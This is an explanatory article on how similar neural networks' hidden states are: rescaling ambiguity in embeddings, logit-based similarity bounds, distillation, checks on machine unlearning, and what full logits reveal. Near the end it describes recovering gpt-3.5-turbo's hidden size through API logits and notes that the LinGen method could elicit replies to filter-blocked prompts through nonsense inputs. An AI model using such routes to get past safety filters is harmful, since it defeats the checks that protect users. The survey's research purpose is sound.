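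Two items with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Dividing every item's second coordinate by 10 raises the cosine to 0.98, and dividing the first coordinate by 10 instead lowers it to −0.98. In either case, every prediction stays the same if the matching coordinate of every user vector is multiplied by 10. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one scaling that preserves the predictions gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

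Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. Three reasonable scalings of one trained model produced very different patterns of similarity between the items. A second common penalty, which applies to the user and item vectors separately, fixes the scale and so makes the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the most meaningful ones. They expect similar trouble in deep networks but prove it only for linear models. One remedy they suggest is comparing the predicted scores, which rescaling cannot affect.

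### Nearly equal outputs

The identifiability theorem applies only to networks with exactly equal outputs, which separately trained networks almost never have. Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal outputs, as measured by KL divergence, do not guarantee nearly matching hidden states.

A simplified version of the construction has six classes, with token vectors of length $\rho$ spaced evenly around a circle. Each image's hidden state has length 1 and points in the same direction as the correct class's token vector. In the first model, "truck", "ship" and "horse" are adjacent in that order. The second model swaps "ship" and "horse", moving both their token vectors and their hidden states. An invertible linear map can stretch, rotate or reflect the circle, but it cannot swap two neighboring classes while keeping the other four in order, so no such map turns one model's hidden states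 into the other's.

On a truck image, both models rank "truck" first and differ only in the runners-up. The first model assigns a higher probability to "ship" than to "horse", and the second does the opposite. Raising $\rho$ from 6 to 20 leaves the hidden states unchanged, but it reduces the KL divergence from 0.27 nats to 0.0009 because the probability of "truck" rises from 0.91 to 0.9999, leaving hardly any for the runners-up.

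Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of models of this kind and measured how closely the models' hidden states were related. They used the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one set of vectors is an invertible linear transformation of the other and close to 0 when the sets have no linear relation.

| Length of token vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
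| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

It follows that two classifiers can both be almost perfect on their training data and still have hidden states with no close linear relation.

Nielsen and colleagues propose a log-likelihood variance distance, which gives less likely labels more influence by comparing log-probabilities without weighting them by probability. For each label, it divides the log-probabilities by a measure of how much they vary across inputs, then takes the variance of the difference between the two models. It makes a similar comparison across labels for each input in a chosen set, and the largest discrepancy determines the distance. In the simulated pair, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while KL fell almost to zero.

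If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and the two models' representations have $M$ dimensions, the dissimilarity of those representations is provably at most $2M\varepsilon$, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The guarantee is informative only when $2M\varepsilon$ is below 1. This requires a distance below 0.25 with two dimensions, but below about 0.0001 with 4,096 dimensions, which separately trained language models are unlikely to reach.

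Existence proofs do not show that training produces such pairs. To look for one, Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier with a two-dimensional final hidden state on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In one run, the truck images lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they lay between the automobiles and the horses. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

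This resembles the construction, but the two models have equal performance, not nearly equal outputs. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1 nats, over 20 times the divergence between a language model and a good 4-bit copy of it. Each class also has only two neighbours in two dimensions, which probably makes such rearrangements more likely than in a wide layer.

Another experiment gives some reason to expect larger networks to be more similar to each other. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks, with layers of 16 to 256 units, to classify points in a plane, using twenty random seeds for each width. Wider networks had more similar outputs, as measured by the new distance, and more similar representations. Both measures also varied less between seeds.

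### A guarantee from logits

A follow-up paper uses a simpler measure. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) subtract the mean from each logit vector and take the average squared distance between the two models' vectors $u$ and $u'$:

$$d^2=\mathbb{E}_x\,\|u(x)-u'(x)\|^2$$

They prove that the mean canonical correlation between the hidden states is at least

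$$1-\frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions and $\mu_m$ is the variance of the logits along the direction in which they vary least, among the $m$ directions the model can use. If a model hardly uses one of its dimensions, $\mu_m$ is tiny and the guarantee is weak.

A small KL divergence can also limit the logit distance, but only if no token's probability is ever below some minimum $\tau$:

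$$d^2\le\frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

For language models, this limit is too loose to be useful. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the minimum probability is one in a billion. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats then guarantees only that the typical difference per logit is below about 590. But the minimum probability alone guarantees that it is at most 20.7, because every log-probability lies between −20.7 and 0.

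The difference between the two measures matters in practice for distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on SUB, a set of synthetic bird images with 33 classes, and also taught them to represent attributes such as crest colour. They then trained students to match a teacher's outputs and tested whether a linear probe could recover the attributes from the student's final hidden state.

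| Model | Accuracy on bird class | Accuracy of probe on attribute | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give an accuracy of 0.03, so the final layer of the student trained on KL had lost nearly all of this information, or at least nearly all that a linear probe can read. The student's accuracy on the bird classes did not reveal this. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of 100 image classes, training on logits raised the mean canonical correlation from about 0.52 to 0.77.

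These results do not isolate the effect of the measure. On SUB, the students trained on logits ended up closer to the teacher even in KL divergence, which the other students were trained to minimize. The experiments don't include language models, where most logits belong to very unlikely tokens. Nielsen and colleagues point out that those logits may be partly noise, which a student trained on logits would learn to copy. They also cite work that found linear similarity between networks after ordinary training, so something other than the size of the KL divergence may make networks similar in practice.

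### Checking that a model has forgotten

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training records, for instance after a person asks a company to delete their data. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without those records, but this takes a lot of compute, so engineers often use faster approximations. They usually judge the result by the model's outputs, measuring accuracy on the forgotten and retained records and running a membership inference attack, which uses the model's loss to predict whether a record was in the training data. An attack accuracy near 50% means the attack does no better than chance.

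In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) ask whether models that pass these checks still hold traces of the forgotten records. They trained small classifiers on ten tabular datasets and removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data with four approximate methods. For each record, they measured the cosine similarity between the last hidden layers of the unlearned model and a retrained model. Their main score is the mean similarity for forgotten records minus the median for retained ones. A negative score means the two models' hidden layers match less closely on forgotten records than on retained ones.

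All four methods passed the output checks on average. The score was negative in all 12 combinations of method and fraction, and significantly so in 10. A fifth method gave the same result. But the gaps were tiny, and they depended on comparing a mean with a median. The table gives the scores for removing 1% of the data.

| Unlearning method | Score using median of retained records | Score using mean of retained records |
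|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −0.00077 | +0.00040 |
| NegGrad+ | −0.00470 | −0.00242 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.00112 | +0.00013 |
| SCRUB | −0.00121 | −0.00001 |

A few poorly matched records can pull a group's mean below its median. If the retained and forgotten records both had similarities of 0.999, 0.998 and 0.980, the score would be −0.0057 rather than zero. When the mean was used for both groups, only 3 of the 12 combinations remained significant, and 5 changed sign.

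Cosma and Finke checked that the score averages about zero between pairs of retrained models. However, those models started from different random seeds and had an average similarity of 0.431. The original and retrained models in the main experiment shared a seed and had an average similarity of 0.993. The check therefore doesn't rule out a bias that appears only when nearly all similarities are close to 1. When the researchers trained in small batches, as is usual, the score became positive for three of the four methods.

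The low cosine similarity of 0.431 may reflect different coordinates rather than different information, because cosine similarity does not account for a linear map between two models' hidden states. Mean canonical correlation does, but it does not give a score for each record, which Cosma and Finke wanted.

A second score needs no retrained model. It ranks each forgotten record's distance to its nearest retained record against the distances between retained records. A value of 0.50 means that forgotten records are about as close to retained records as retained records are to one another. Cosma and Finke applied the score to a network that classified the gender of people in photographs, where the forgotten records were all the pictures of certain people. When these pictures made up 1% of the data, the score was 0.94 before unlearning, 0.91 after gradient ascent, 0.87 after fine-tuning and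 0.24 after SCRUB, which overshot 0.50.

The high scores may come from memorized identities, but they could also reflect which people the researchers removed. Scoring a model retrained without those people would help separate the two explanations, but no such score is reported for the face experiment. On the tabular data, retrained models scored about the same as unlearned ones, including on datasets where the scores were well above 0.50. RULER therefore gives a good reason to inspect hidden states after unlearning, but only weak evidence that these methods leave traces. Cosma and Finke don't demonstrate a way to exploit such traces in a classifier that reveals only its outputs.

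### What full outputs reveal

Full logit vectors still contain a good deal of information about a network, including the size of its hidden state. The network computes every logit vector by multiplying a final hidden state by the same matrix of token vectors. If hidden states have two dimensions and the vocabulary has four tokens, the logit vectors have four entries but all lie in one plane, so any third vector is a combination of two others that are not multiples of each other. One can therefore find the size of the hidden state by collecting logit vectors until new ones stop adding dimensions.

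Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used this in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* to estimate that the hidden states of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had about 4,096 dimensions, a figure the company had not published. The queries cost under $1,000. The plane (or its equivalent in more dimensions) differs between models, so it can also be used to identify which model produced a full output.

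Logits also carry information about the input that isn't needed for the reply. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probes trained to recover attributes of the input, including background ones, from models with 33 to 41 layers. Probes that used the largest final logits, twice as many as the model had layers (66 to 82), did about as well as probes that followed the top two logits through every layer. Many attributes were recoverable even from the top 20 logits, which some commercial APIs expose.

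These results concern one position at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, look for structure across whole continuations. They build a matrix with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the mean-centered logit that the model gives that token after the prompt and continuation. A row of this matrix contains logits at many possible points in a reply, whereas the log-likelihood vectors described earlier contain only one number for each text.

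The rank of a matrix is the number of rows needed to build all the others as weighted sums. Golowich and colleagues found that matrices with up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations were close to matrices of much lower rank. The $i$-th largest singular value, which measures how much the $i$-th dimension contributes, fell roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.536 for OLMo-7B and 0.374 for an untrained OLMo-1B, so the model learns this structure.

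If the power law's exponent is above one half, a fixed rank achieves a given accuracy however large the matrix grows, but below one half the required rank grows in proportion to the matrix's size. Even above one half, the fixed rank can be too large to be useful in practice. If the power law held exactly with an exponent of 0.536, capturing 90% of the sum of squared entries in a matrix of unlimited size would take a rank above ten trillion.

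A more direct test of the structure is whether it can generate text. Suppose the rows for many other prompts, with weights $v_h$, add up to approximately the row for a target prompt. The method, LinGen, then writes a reply to the target without showing it to the model during generation:

1. Add the reply so far to each of the other prompts, and run the model on all of them.
2. Combine the resulting logit vectors $L_{h,t}$ using the weights, and sample the next token from $\mathrm{softmax}\big(\sum_h v_h L_{h,t}\big)$.
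3. Add the token to the reply and repeat.

Golowich and colleagues tested this on 50 target prompts from Wikipedia, with five replies of 15 tokens each. The KL divergence from OLMo-1B's true distribution was lower than for every baseline, including an earlier checkpoint of the same model. When they scrambled the tokens of the other prompts into nonsense, the divergence rose but stayed below the baselines, and most replies still clearly reflected the target prompt.

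The method does need the target prompt earlier, because Golowich and colleagues found the weights by running the model on the target followed by many other continuations. They expect that a different model could supply the weights, since the relationships between prompts were similar across models, but they did not test this. If it worked, someone could use innocuous-looking nonsense to get a reply to a prompt that a safety filter would block.

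*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on the same property and notes that logits have much more structure than raw probabilities. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model's logit matrices have rank at most $d$ if and only if a simple recurrent model with $d$ dimensions can produce the same distribution over texts. The recurrent model keeps one vector as its memory, multiplies it by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position, and uses another matrix to turn the result into logits. A transformer with exactly this property would assign every text the same probability as the recurrent model, even though the recurrent model has no attention layers.
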